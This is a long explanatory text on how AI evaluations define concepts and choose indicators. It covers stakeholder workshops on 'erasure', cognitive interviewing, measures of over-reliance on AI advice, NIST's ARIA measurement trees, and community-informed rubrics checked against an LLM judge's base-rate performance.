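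One remark on the worksheet was "What have rich people contributed to the world anyway?" A participant pointed out that the speaker was obviously not rich, and asked who can do the erasing. A chatbot has no such position in society. Some participants thought this made its remarks more serious, because its answers represent the company behind it. One contrasted Google's search results, which come from many sources, with an AI summary, for which Google itself is responsible. The researchers left open whether a test should take the speaker into account. If it did, the same sentence could get different scores in two products.

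Participants decided that exclusion becomes erasure when it denies a group recognition or legitimacy, or when it strengthens a harmful hierarchy. They did not consider "This event is limited to women only" to be erasure. They did when the speaker went on to tell trans women to make their own spaces instead of "invading ours", because that denies that trans women are women.

The taxonomy's template for this pattern includes "[Social group] only", which the first remark fits exactly, so a scorer who matched remarks to templates would count it. Corvi and colleagues' full definition requires speech to disempower a group, so it might exclude the remark. The handout's simplified definition left out this condition, which may have caused some of the confusion. Evaluators who simplify a definition for participants should check that they haven't removed the part needed to decide hard cases.

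### Gaps in the definition

Participants also used "erasure" for things that the taxonomy leaves out or barely covers, such as failing to credit a group for what it created. One participant described companies repackaging mahjong, which Chinese people have played for generations, and selling it to white customers as an original creation. Others mentioned school history that leaves out where scientific discoveries came from. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding this pattern to the taxonomy.

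The addition would bring the definition closer to ordinary usage but make it less coherent. Corvi and colleagues based all twelve patterns on one principle, that erasing speech treats people as more alike than they are. They acknowledge that leaving out an inventor's name doesn't necessarily do that, so the definition would need a second principle or a broader one.

Several participants also counted dismissive labels such as "conspiracy theorist", "anti-vaxxer" and "MAGA", because people stop listening to anyone who receives one. The researchers treat this as an open question. The labels take away people's credibility, but they refer to political positions rather than marginalised social groups. Including them would make the definition hard to distinguish from one of insult or unfair dismissal.

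A third gap was control of the narrative, where leaving out or compressing information determines what people come to accept as real. Participants saw this as building up over time through institutions and the media, which makes it difficult to find in a single remark.

### Single outputs and patterns of outputs

The same idea came up in one of the scenarios, where a story generator receives five prompts, such as "first kiss" and "secret admirer", and writes about a heterosexual couple every time. None of the stories is offensive. A participant said it would be erasure if the system kept making the same assumption "even after prompting 100 times".

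The number of prompts also matters statistically. Suppose a generator writes about a same-sex couple in 5 per cent of its stories, at random. The chance that none appears in five stories is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so an evaluator can learn very little about the generator from the five stories in the scenario. The chance that none appears in 100 stories is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. After 100 stories without a same-sex couple, an evaluator could be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5 per cent.

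A test that scores each story separately would find no erasure in any of the 100, so the total would also be zero. The evaluator needs a different indicator, such as the share of stories with a same-sex couple. Deciding what that share should be is again a question about meaning. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the evaluator has to state what the stories should reflect, such as the population, the generator's users or published fiction.

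Other researchers already measure erasure across many outputs. Qadri (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, distinguishes omission, where a culture does not appear, from simplification. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 outputs to see whether language models kept the cultural markers in texts written in different varieties of English. On average, the models dropped 10.26 per cent of the markers. They dropped politeness conventions, honorifics and similar features 1.9 times as often as individual words, and the rate varied 5.9-fold between models. The outputs often kept the original meaning, so an accuracy check would not have detected the loss. A system that routinely removes honorifics is harder to defend than an editor who removes one from a single letter.

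### Why participants see the definition late

Nguyen and colleagues settled on the order of the activities after four pilots in June and July 2025, each with three or four people. In the second pilot, they presented the taxonomy first. Participants found it too complex and recommended starting with open discussion. In the third, participants began with their own definitions and experiences. This worked well, but they then had to judge whether one another's examples counted as erasure, which they said "felt bad". In the fourth, participants labeled prepared remarks before seeing the taxonomy, and the researchers kept that order.

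The researchers give two reasons for withholding the definition. People who see it early tend to repeat its categories, so the researchers can't tell what they thought beforehand. These people also treat labelling as a comprehension test and worry about applying the definition correctly. The pilots are weak evidence about the effect of order alone, because they were tiny and the researchers changed several things each time.

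Survey research provides stronger evidence that a list of options narrows people's answers. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them in the 2008 US presidential election. The economy was the choice of 58 per cent of voters when interviewers read out five options, but only 35 per cent when voters answered in their own words. The share who named something that wasn't on the list was 8 per cent with the options and 43 per cent without them. Stakeholders who start from a list of twelve patterns may likewise leave out any that aren't on it.

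Nguyen and colleagues gave participants some examples at the start, because people need something concrete to respond to. These examples may have steered the discussion, though probably less than a full taxonomy would have.

When participants finally saw the handout, they tended to say that it looked comprehensive or made sense, probably in part because a finished taxonomy looks authoritative and finding a fault in it takes more effort than agreeing. Acquiescence bias, which Pew Research Center describes as a tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey presents, probably contributed too. It is stronger among people who know less about the subject and when an interviewer is present. Both conditions applied in the workshops, where few participants are likely to have known any speech act theory.

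People may also want to please the researcher. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, conducted 450 interviews about technology in Bangalore. Respondents were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer the technology they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the alternative was identical. When the interviewer was foreign and needed a translator, they were five times more likely to prefer it. The study didn't test definitions, but an evaluator who asks "does our definition look right?" creates a similar situation.

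The handout described the definition as a work in progress, which may have helped. Nguyen and colleagues also advise facilitators to ask directly what is missing, what is unclear and where the definition doesn't fit people's experience. They recommend asking when and for whom a remark might be erasure, because asking "Is this erasure?" led to stalled and uncomfortable exchanges in the pilots. The final worksheet still opens every scenario with "Is this erasure?" Pew counters acquiescence by offering a choice between alternative statements. An evaluator could adapt this by showing people two versions of a definition, such as one that counts women-only events and one that doesn't, and asking them to choose one and explain why.

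### The three essential activities

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators with less time run at least activities 1, 4 and 5. Having people describe their experiences before they see the definition shows what they care about. Labelling shows where they draw boundaries, including some they could not have stated in the abstract. Critique lets them confirm patterns they hadn't thought of and object to others. It also gives them words for earlier disagreements, and some participants asked to go back to the labelling worksheet after reading the handout.

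The rail operator could test its definition of an explanation with these three activities. Screeners and former applicants would first describe a time when somebody gave them a reason for a decision, and say whether it helped. They would then label 20 of the chatbot's replies, and only afterwards see the template that connects a position to a requirement and evidence. A former applicant might say that a reason helps only if it tells her what to change before she applies again. The template doesn't require that, and a screener might never have thought of it.

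The shorter version leaves out the scenarios, which provided much of the evidence about harm across many outputs. Critique is then the only source of evidence on consequential validity. An evaluator whose system gives similar answers to thousands of people would benefit from keeping at least one scenario about repeated use.

### Limits of the workshops

Nguyen and colleagues tested one definition of one concept in one city. Thirteen of the 23 participants identified as Asian, 17 were aged 25 to 34, and about half used AI professionally. Several examples concerned Indian, Taiwanese or Chinese identity, and a different group would probably have raised other cases.

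Participants also leaned politically liberal. This matters for a concept like erasure because one remark on the worksheet was "I think the rules should apply the same way to everyone," which many conservatives would call a principle of fairness. The agreement in the workshops therefore doesn't show that people across the political spectrum would accept the definition.

The researchers acknowledge that designing the activities around an existing definition may have anchored participants to it and hidden other ways of framing the concept. They also had some stake in the result, since four of the six had co-authored the definition. To avoid bias, one of these four did not code the transcripts and only checked the interpretation of the theory.

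The paper does not report how many participants gave each label to each of the 40 remarks, so readers cannot tell whether "often labelled harmful but not erasure" means 12 people or 20, or which remarks participants disagreed on most.

The main limitation is that the researchers suggested refinements to the definition but did not build an instrument afterwards. Nobody has shown that a test based on the refined definition would produce more valid scores than one based on the original. One way to find out would be to have scorers label the same outputs with each definition, then compare both sets of labels with those a new group of stakeholders gives unaided.

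### Cognitive interviewing

In the 1980s, survey researchers developed a related method, called cognitive interviewing, for testing the wording of a question. A person answers a draft question and tells the interviewer how they understood it and arrived at the answer. Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, bases the method on a four-stage model in which the person has to understand the question, recall the relevant information, decide how to answer (including how honestly), and fit the answer to the options provided.

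In the think-aloud version, the person talks through their thoughts while answering, and the interviewer says little. In verbal probing, the interviewer asks follow-up questions. Thinking aloud introduces less interviewer bias, but many people find it difficult and some go off topic.

Willis describes a draft survey question that asked whether anyone in the household had ever received "vocational rehabilitation services" from a state or other programme. The interviewer asked, "What, to you, is a 'vocational rehabilitation program'?" Some people thought it meant any kind of physical therapy. They could have answered yes without hesitation, and nothing in the survey data would have revealed the mistake. The researchers split the question in two and changed "vocational" to "job".

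The rail operator could probe its definition of evidence, "something a reader could check against the application form", in the same way. An interviewer could show a screener a reply, ask whether it gives evidence, and then ask, "What did you look at to decide that?" If the screener looked only at the chatbot's summary of the form, the operator needs to specify in the definition that the reader must be able to check against the original form. Probes should not hint at an answer. Willis recommends listing all the reasonable readings of a term instead of suggesting one.

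Interviewers typically see five to ten people, revise the draft, and repeat with new people if necessary. Tasson, Bonato and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation*, found 210 studies that used the think-aloud method, but only 84 described it fully enough for others to repeat. Among those 84, the median sample was 21 people and the median session lasted 47.7 minutes. Half the studies changed, removed or added questions as a result, but 64 per cent held only one round, which leaves no chance to test new wording in the same way.

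The method also works with several stakeholder groups. In *What do you think it means?*, Patel-Syed, Becker and colleagues (2024) used it to test a 22-item draft measure of overdose risk for patients in opioid treatment. When they wrote the paper, they had interviewed six programme leaders, three supervisors and four counsellors, and planned to interview patients next. They asked about individual words, such as "dose", and practical matters, such as how often patients should complete the measure. Where the groups disagreed, the researchers planned to bring representatives together to decide.

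Cognitive interviews and workshops reveal different problems. An interview can show that a screener has misread "evidence", which better wording can fix. Because each person interprets the draft alone, interviews are less suited to revealing that screeners and applicants understand the definition but want different things from it. Workshops can reveal this kind of disagreement, as when participants excluded white men from erasure without having misread anything. It therefore makes sense to hold workshops while the meaning is still open, and cognitive interviews once there is a draft that scorers will have to apply.

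## Choosing indicators for a local goal

Once stakeholders accept a definition and scorers can understand it, evaluators still need to decide what to count. The rail operator may have defined over-reliance, but its software records only clicks, so someone has to decide which clicks are evidence of it. The chosen indicators often fail to capture the local goal, because the easiest evidence to find is data the organisation already collects for other purposes.

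### From business goals to prediction targets

Companies that build predictive models also have to turn a vague goal into a target variable, the quantity that the model will predict. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, including a project on special financing for car buyers. Managers, analysts and engineers negotiate the target as they find out what data they have. Passi and Barocas conclude that the participants rarely discuss values openly during these negotiations.

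Suppose an employer wants personable sales staff. It has no record of who is personable, but it does have sales figures, so it defines a "good" employee as one with high predicted sales. This is a reasonable business decision, but the definition no longer includes the quality the employer originally wanted.

The choice of target can also make a model unfair. Some groups may score lower on the target, or the available data may predict it less accurately for them. The records may also be biased, as when police forces use arrests as a proxy for crime. This bias is particularly hard to detect because evaluators usually take their test data from the same source. A model that predicts arrests well will do well on a test labelled with arrests, even if it predicts crime poorly.

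Passi and Barocas also discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can earn an extra $240,000 over four years by splitting a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller ones for wealthier students, who pay the rest of their fees. Some critics blame the university's goal and others blame data mining. Passi and Barocas argue that both overlook the decisions people make in between, about what a good student is and how to weigh quality against revenue and diversity.

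A later study suggests why data scientists so often choose convenient targets. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about targets they had chosen in past projects, and also gave them a hypothetical project to work on. The data scientists wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, easy to predict, usable elsewhere and affordable. When a candidate failed on one of these criteria, they sometimes swapped it for another, combined several outcomes into one or gave up the project.

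Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, meaning making do with the materials at hand. They object that much advice on measurement assumes people will define a concept first and then collect data to fit it, when data scientists usually have to work with data that already exist. The objection also applies to evaluators, who have no model to train and so needn't care whether an indicator is easy to predict, but who find an existing log just as tempting. It would help to write down why the team chose each indicator, so that readers can tell whether the team chose it because it was valid or because the data were easy to get.

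### When a proxy is good enough

Using a proxy can be reasonable. Waters points out in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* that health researchers use surrogate endpoints, early signs that stand in for outcomes that take years to appear. An evaluator might similarly check whether a diagnostic tool changes doctors' decisions, as an early sign of better care. This works only if the evaluator knows how the decisions relate to patients' health, since a tool can also change decisions for the worse.

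Proxies often lose distinctions that matter to the people concerned. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a bank that turns "creditworthiness" into the probability of missing a payment. Unless the bank refines this measure, a borrower who pays a week late counts the same as one who never pays. The paper also notes that a team has to choose whom its predictions cover. A team predicting who won't finish high school could look at pupils in the seventh, ninth or eleventh grade. By the eleventh grade, some of the pupils who most needed help may already have dropped out.

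The same result on an indicator can also reflect either good or bad behaviour. In the classroom example from Briggs and colleagues, one yes-or-no criterion is whether a pupil asked the chatbot if their answers were correct. A pupil who asks every time may be depending on the chatbot's approval, while one who asks about a single doubtful answer is being careful. Briggs and colleagues describe both behaviours, but the dataset records both as "yes". To distinguish them, the evaluator would also have to record how often the pupil asked and whether they ever challenged the reply.

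### Over-reliance in yes-or-no decisions

The most convenient indicator of over-reliance is the override rate, the share of cases in which people reject an AI system's advice. Many organisations could calculate it from their logs. A low rate does not always mean that people accept advice blindly, nor does a high rate always mean that they are exercising independent judgement.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that also account for who was right. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The measures cover only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. If the question has two possible answers, either the person's first answer or the AI's advice must be right in these cases.

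- *Relative AI reliance* is the number of initial errors that people correct after right advice, divided by all the initial errors that met with right advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the number of right answers that people keep against wrong advice, divided by all the initially right answers that met with wrong advice.

People over-rely on the AI when they give up a correct answer to follow its wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they keep a wrong answer despite its correct advice.

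Suppose two teams use the same tool, and each initially disagrees with it in 100 cases. For each team, the tool is right in 60 of these cases and wrong in 40.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the tool when it is right | 45 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Follows the tool when it is wrong | 24 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| Overrides the tool | 15 + 16 = 31 | 0 + 31 = 31 |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 100% |
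| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 77.5% |
| Right final answers | 45 + 16 = 61 | 60 + 31 = 91 |

Both teams override the tool 31 times, but Team B does so only when the tool is wrong, while nearly half of Team A's overrides reject good advice. Team A gives up 24 of its 40 right answers, and Team B gives up nine. A manager who looked only at the log would think the two teams were equally careful.

The override rate also changes with the quality of the tool. If an update made the tool right in 80 of every 100 disagreements, Team B would override it only about 16 times, assuming the team still followed all the right advice and kept 77.5 per cent of its own right answers. The manager might conclude that the staff had become complacent, although they were just as good at spotting the tool's mistakes.

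In this example, an evaluator could also easily credit the model with an effect that comes from its users. If the organisation piloted the tool only with Team B, it would find 91 right answers in 100 disputed cases and might expect the same everywhere. Team A, using the same tool and getting equally good advice, would reach 61. The organisation would not find this difference by testing the tool alone or by comparing one team's results before and after it started using the tool.

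Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where a person's initial answer matches the advice, because these don't show whether the person relied on it. Earlier studies often counted how much wrong advice people accepted, without asking for their initial answer. Suppose Team B initially agrees with the tool in another 300 cases, and both are wrong in 30 of them. By the older method, the team accepted wrong advice in 39 of 70 cases, or 56 per cent. But in 30 of those 39 cases, it would have made the same mistake without the tool.

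### What experiments have found

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was normally 86 per cent accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

Without explanations, participants corrected 30 per cent of their wrong answers when the AI was right, keeping the other 70 per cent, and kept 72 per cent of their right answers when the AI was wrong. People who stuck to their initial answer seven times out of ten, whatever the AI advised, would have produced almost the same figures. Schemmer and colleagues therefore seem too generous in taking the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

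With explanations, participants corrected 39 per cent of their errors. They kept 69 per cent of their right answers and 61 per cent of their wrong ones, which suggests a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. The increase in corrections was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in right answers kept was not significant.

Other studies confirm that evaluators need both measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. An evaluator who reported only one of these results could recommend the examples or warn against them, depending on which one.

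Combining cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong into one score can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, people overrode wrong advice about equally often with and without explanations (37.7 and 40.0 per cent, not a significant difference). The researchers warn against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

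Schemmer and colleagues' method changes the task by asking for an initial answer. Earlier research found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to think for themselves first, so a trial of this kind may underestimate over-reliance in everyday use. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead using answers from people working without the AI to estimate what someone would have answered alone. That avoids interrupting the work, but the initial answer is then a guess. The measures also cover one decision at a time, so they can't show whether staff are gradually losing a skill.

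### Defining a right answer

The researchers could score the hotel reviews because crowdworkers had written the fake ones to order. Most workplaces have no such independent record of the right answer, known as ground truth. An employer may learn how its recruits perform, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. It could ask experienced staff to judge a sample of applications without seeing the tool's advice, but it would then be treating their decisions as the right answers.

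The choice of standard can reverse a result. Suppose a panel of managers decided the right answers for Team B's cases, and a second panel, which gives more weight to experience outside the industry, reviews the same cases. The second panel sides with the tool in 20 of the 31 cases where Team B overrode it, and otherwise agrees with the managers. The tool is now right in 80 of the 100 disagreements. Team B followed it in 60 of those 80 (75 per cent) and kept its own answer in 11 of the 20 cases where that answer was right (55 per cent). This gives the team 71 right answers, when it would have had 80 by always following the tool. The same decisions greatly improved on the tool by the managers' standard but made the results worse by the second panel's.

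The evaluators therefore need to define "right" with the stakeholders, just as they defined over-reliance. But *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. In such cases, evaluators can't calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, but they can still record whether people change their minds and what reasons they give.

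### Agreeing on a threshold

Even with an agreed standard, someone has to decide whether keeping 77.5 per cent of right answers is enough. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if people with the AI perform better than both the people alone and the AI alone. If nothing changes in the cases of agreement, people with the AI beat the AI alone when

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

RSR is relative self-reliance, and RAIR is relative AI reliance. IA is the number of cases in which a person's initial answer was right and the advice was wrong, and CA is the number in which the initial answer was wrong and the advice was right. The left side is what people add by resisting wrong advice, and the right side is what they lose by rejecting right advice.

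By the original standard, the two sides for Team A are 16 and 15. The team also gets 61 answers right, instead of the 40 it would have gotten alone, so its reliance counts as appropriate. But it passes by a single case, after giving up more than half of its right answers. Neither group in the hotel-review experiment met this standard, because advice did not make participants significantly more accurate than they were alone.

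The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious. A hospital that considers a missed cancer much worse than an unnecessary scan would need a different rule. Schemmer and colleagues accept that the required levels depend on the task, and mention legal and ethical requirements as well as performance. Holmes and colleagues leave developing thresholds to future work. Stakeholders should agree on the threshold before the pilot begins, as with the definition of consensus in a Delphi study.

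### Measurement trees and the ARIA pilot

Most constructs need more than one indicator, so evaluators also have to decide how to combine them. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measurement tree, which keeps every step of the combination visible. The data are at the bottom, and each node above them summarises the nodes below it by a stated rule, such as the mean or the maximum. Suppose one construct has the data points 1 and 3 and another has 2 and 2. If every node takes the mean, both constructs score 2, and so does the whole tree. If every node takes the maximum, the constructs score 3 and 2, and the tree scores 3.

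The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used such trees in the pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). According to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were proxies for more sensitive ones. For example, a chatbot that must not reveal television plots stands in for one that handles private or dangerous information, according to the full pilot report (NIST, 2025). It is an open question whether a system that withholds plot details would also protect a customer's address.

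Testers interacted with the applications in three ways. Model testing used scripted prompts, red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules, and field testers used them as ordinary people might. Trained annotators then labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. The trees turn the labels and questionnaire answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, with higher scores being worse. NIST describes the score as a measure of "validity", meaning how well an application meets the requirements of its intended use, not the quality of the test.

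Greenberg and colleagues publish trees for three applications.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B: television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C: meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Readers can't use the scores to rank the applications, because each application used a different model for a different task and the trees don't yet include uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues call application A's risk low and the other two moderate, but they don't state the cutoffs between risk levels.

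The overall score is the highest of the three testing scores. This rule is cautious because a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another, but it also gives great weight to a noisy result. Application C's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, where the samples were small, and field testing gave it only 2.80. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, that the model may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. In the last case, the high score would reflect the test more than the application. The tree shows readers where the 6.30 came from, which they would have no reason to ask if they saw only that number.

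Application B shows how much the rules lower in the tree can matter. Field testers' answers gave risk scores of 5.00 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, 1.67 for inaccuracy and 0 for revealing spoilers. The tree takes the median, 5.00, so the spoiler score has no effect on the result and wouldn't have any even if it were 10, although avoiding spoilers was the point of the task. If the tree took the mean instead, field testing would score 3.46 and the overall score would fall from 4.29 to 3.55.

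The trees also depend on labels that people found difficult to assign. When annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules, they initially answered "yes" in 185 cases, "no" in 445 and "unable to determine" in 111, and gave no determination in another 223. After calibration, NIST reports 49 cases of "yes" and 218 of "no". The share of violations among the "yes" and "no" answers fell from 29 to 18 per cent, though some of the fall may come from which conversations are in the calibrated set, which is much smaller. Even so, a tree's result is still uncertain when it's unclear what counts as a violation, even if readers can see how the labels were combined.

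In the pilot, NIST decided which questions belonged to the construct only after testing. The construct could therefore include only what the questionnaires and annotators had asked about, much as a data scientist's target depends on the available data. For future evaluations, NIST plans to match questions to constructs during the design stage and to explore giving some indicators more weight than others. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

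## Scoring systems with community and expert rubrics

In NIST's pilot, people labelled the conversations, which is slow and expensive. Many evaluators instead write their indicators as a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an output, and have a language model, called an LLM judge, apply it. The scores are valid only if the criteria reflect what people meant and the judge applies them as written, and either condition can fail without the other.

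### Six objects from three communities

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues tested whether image generators depict culturally important objects appropriately, and let the communities concerned decide what "appropriately" meant.

Twenty-seven people took part in hour-long online workshops between December 2024 and April 2025. Ten were blind or had low vision and lived in the UK, nine came from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala, two states in southern India. Researchers who belonged to each community chose two objects for it:

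- for the blind and low-vision participants, a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing notes in raised braille;
- for Tamil Nadu, the Pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds in rows of pits, and the Mridangam, a two-headed drum used in South Indian classical music;
- for Kerala, the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long "snake boat" that crews race at festivals.

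The researchers showed participants up to 10 images of each assistive device and 16 of each Indian object, most of them AI-generated. For each image, participants said whether it could represent the object to the general public, and why. They then listed the criteria that mattered most for a good portrayal.

The Indian participants met in groups of four or five, so disagreements came up in discussion. The blind and low-vision participants met the researchers individually, heard a description of each image, and could invite a sighted partner. A blind member of the team had written a template to keep the descriptions consistent, so each one of a cane covered its shape, material and colour. But a feature missing from the template was unlikely to come up unless a sighted partner noticed it.

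### Turning remarks into yes-or-no criteria

The researchers separated the visual features that participants mentioned from the reasons they gave. For example, participants from Tamil Nadu explained that the leather straps along the Mridangam's body are needed to tune it. The researchers made the straps a criterion and included the reason in a broader theme, that the object must work.

A second theme common to all three communities was that viewers should not mistake the object for something else. Blind participants objected to canes that looked like walking sticks, whose users are mostly sighted. A participant from Kerala said of the Kasavu saree that "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

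Johnson and colleagues left out features that participants considered less essential. They also left out features that participants disagreed about, such as red reflective tape on a cane, which is one of several ways to handle a contested criterion. This left 48 criteria for the six objects. The guide cane has seven:

- the cane is not deformed;
- the handle is not curved;
- the cane is shaped like a long stick, about five feet;
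- the body has white sections;
- there is a tip at the bottom;
- it is not a wooden walking stick;
- it has no decorative stripes, like those of a candy cane.

An image counts as appropriate only if it meets every criterion. The researchers chose this rule because it is simple and gives a yes-or-no result that they could compare with the participants' own verdicts. It suits faults that make an object useless, such as unreadable braille. It is harsher on an image of a saree, which fails if the pleats and drape aren't clear, even if the colour, border and fabric are correct.

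To check the rubrics, the researchers applied them by hand to the workshop images. The results matched the majority verdict of participants for 90 per cent of the images of assistive devices and 83 per cent of the images of Indian objects. Perfect agreement was impossible because participants disagreed with one another on a third of the images. The researchers acknowledge that the check is partly circular, because they had derived the criteria from the same verdicts.

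The rubrics were also stricter than the participants for five of the six objects. Participants accepted half of the saree images, but only 31 per cent passed the rubric. This is partly because the researchers counted "needs improvement" as acceptance, and an image that needs improvement probably fails at least one criterion.

### Rubrics written by a model

Workshops take time, so Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a rubric for each object. Its criteria largely overlapped with the community's for the saree and differed most for the braille notetaker.

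| Object | GPT-4o's rubric | What the community said |
|---|---|---|
| Braille notetaker | Must have a screen for visual feedback | A screen is no use to a blind reader |
| Guide cane | Must have a red band near the bottom | A red band often signals that the user is deafblind, so it should not be required |
| Mridangam | Does not mention the black discs on the drumheads | The discs are essential to the drum's tone |
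| Pallanguzhi | Must have seven pits in each row | The number varies from five to seven |
| Kasavu saree | May be cotton or silk | Must be cotton |

The notetaker criterion would have reversed the result for some images, failing an accurately drawn device and passing one with a screen. The omission from the Mridangam rubric is harder to spot because the whole rubric looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know the drum.

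The researchers suggest that evaluators could show a model-written rubric to a few community members and hold workshops only if it turns out to be seriously wrong. This would save a lot of work but would be less likely to reveal preferences. For example, both QWERTY and braille keyboards are common on notetakers, but blind participants preferred to see braille ones, which emphasise touch and support their campaign for public investment in accessible technology. The final rubric accepts either keyboard, so this preference does not affect the scores, even though workshops were held.

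GPT-4o wrote only one rubric per object, and a newer model may know more about braille devices. However, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, reports that studies from 2026 still find problems with model-written criteria. In one study, replacing them with human-written criteria improved the accuracy of state-of-the-art judges by an average of 27 per cent on 1,147 difficult comparisons. The models had focused on format and length and neglected unstated requirements, such as whether a task was feasible or safe. In another study, rubrics that a model generated without much care reduced GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6 per cent without a rubric to 42.9 per cent.

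### Checking a judge against the base rate

Johnson and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the community's rubrics. Five image generators each produced 10 images of each of the six objects, 300 in total. The researcher who had led the work on each rubric labelled the images by hand, and GPT-4o scored them five times with the same criteria. GPT-4o's final verdict of appropriate or inappropriate matched the researcher's on 78 to 88 per cent of the images, depending on the object.

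The researchers had accepted only 44 of the 300 images. With a base rate (the share of images that are really appropriate) this low, a judge could reach high agreement by always answering "inappropriate". The table compares the judge with a program that does this without looking at the image. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Object | Images the researcher accepted | Judge's agreement | Agreement from always answering "inappropriate" | Judge's acceptances that the researcher shared |
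|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% | 77% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% | 25% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% | 33% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% | 36% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% | 50% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% | 0% |

The judge does better than the constant answer only for the guide cane, and ties with it for the saree. Over all 300 images, the judge agrees with the researchers 83 per cent of the time and the constant answer 85 per cent. Johnson and colleagues point out the imbalance and report the judge's agreement separately for accepted and rejected images, but they don't compare the judge with the constant answer.

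The judge is still more useful than a program that rejects everything, because it finds some of the good images. It accepted 84 per cent of the cane images that the researcher had accepted, and rejected 83 per cent of the others. The average of these two rates is 83.5 per cent, while a program that gave every image the same answer would average 50 per cent. The judge's average is 87.5 per cent for the saree, 80.5 for the Mridangam, 74 for the notetaker and 56 for the Pallanguzhi.

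The figure that matters depends on how the evaluator will use the judge. For a charity picking out usable pictures of braille notetakers, it is the one in the last column, since three out of four images the judge accepted were wrong. Someone comparing image generators needs to know how many good images the judge rejects. The researcher accepted eight of the 10 Pallanguzhi boards by GPT Image-1, the newest of the five generators. But the judge recognised only 22 per cent of good boards, so it would probably accept about two of those eight. It would therefore greatly understate the best generator's lead, and its agreement with people would fall as generators improved.

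The same check is useful when comparing a rubric with the community's own verdicts. The Mridangam rubric matched the participants' verdicts on 88 per cent of the 16 workshop images. But it rejected all 16, while participants accepted two, so it did no better than a constant answer would have. The rubrics for the other five objects did better than a constant answer.

GPT Image-1 also made 29 of the 44 accepted images in the main test. Some of its lead may come from the prompts. It received a short prompt, while the researchers gave longer descriptions to three generators that did badly with short ones. The published examples of these longer descriptions include a saree "neatly folded" on a table and a boat with intricate carvings. A generator that followed them could fail the criteria that require a visible drape and a plain bow.

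### Results for single criteria

The judge's agreement on individual criteria varied much more than its agreement on the final verdict. Agreement was above 80 per cent on 44 per cent of the 48 criteria and below 50 per cent on about 10 per cent. Johnson and colleagues found that the judge did well on obvious features such as colour and badly on shapes, arrangements and materials.

The base rate also complicates this comparison. One of the best results was 98 per cent agreement on whether a cane has white sections. The researcher had found white sections on every cane, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. Compared with always giving the more common answer for each criterion, the judge does better on 17 of the 48 criteria, ties on four and does worse on 27. This comparison favours the constant answer, because it assumes that someone already knows which answer is more common,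 but it shows that a judge can have a high agreement rate and still do no better than a constant answer.

Some of the judge's mistakes concern features the communities cared about most. The judge found valid braille in 66 per cent of the notetaker images, while the researcher found it in 10 per cent. It found the Mridangam's tuning straps in 88 per cent of images, while the researcher found them in 32 per cent. For the Pallanguzhi, it missed every board whose pits were not round and evenly spaced.

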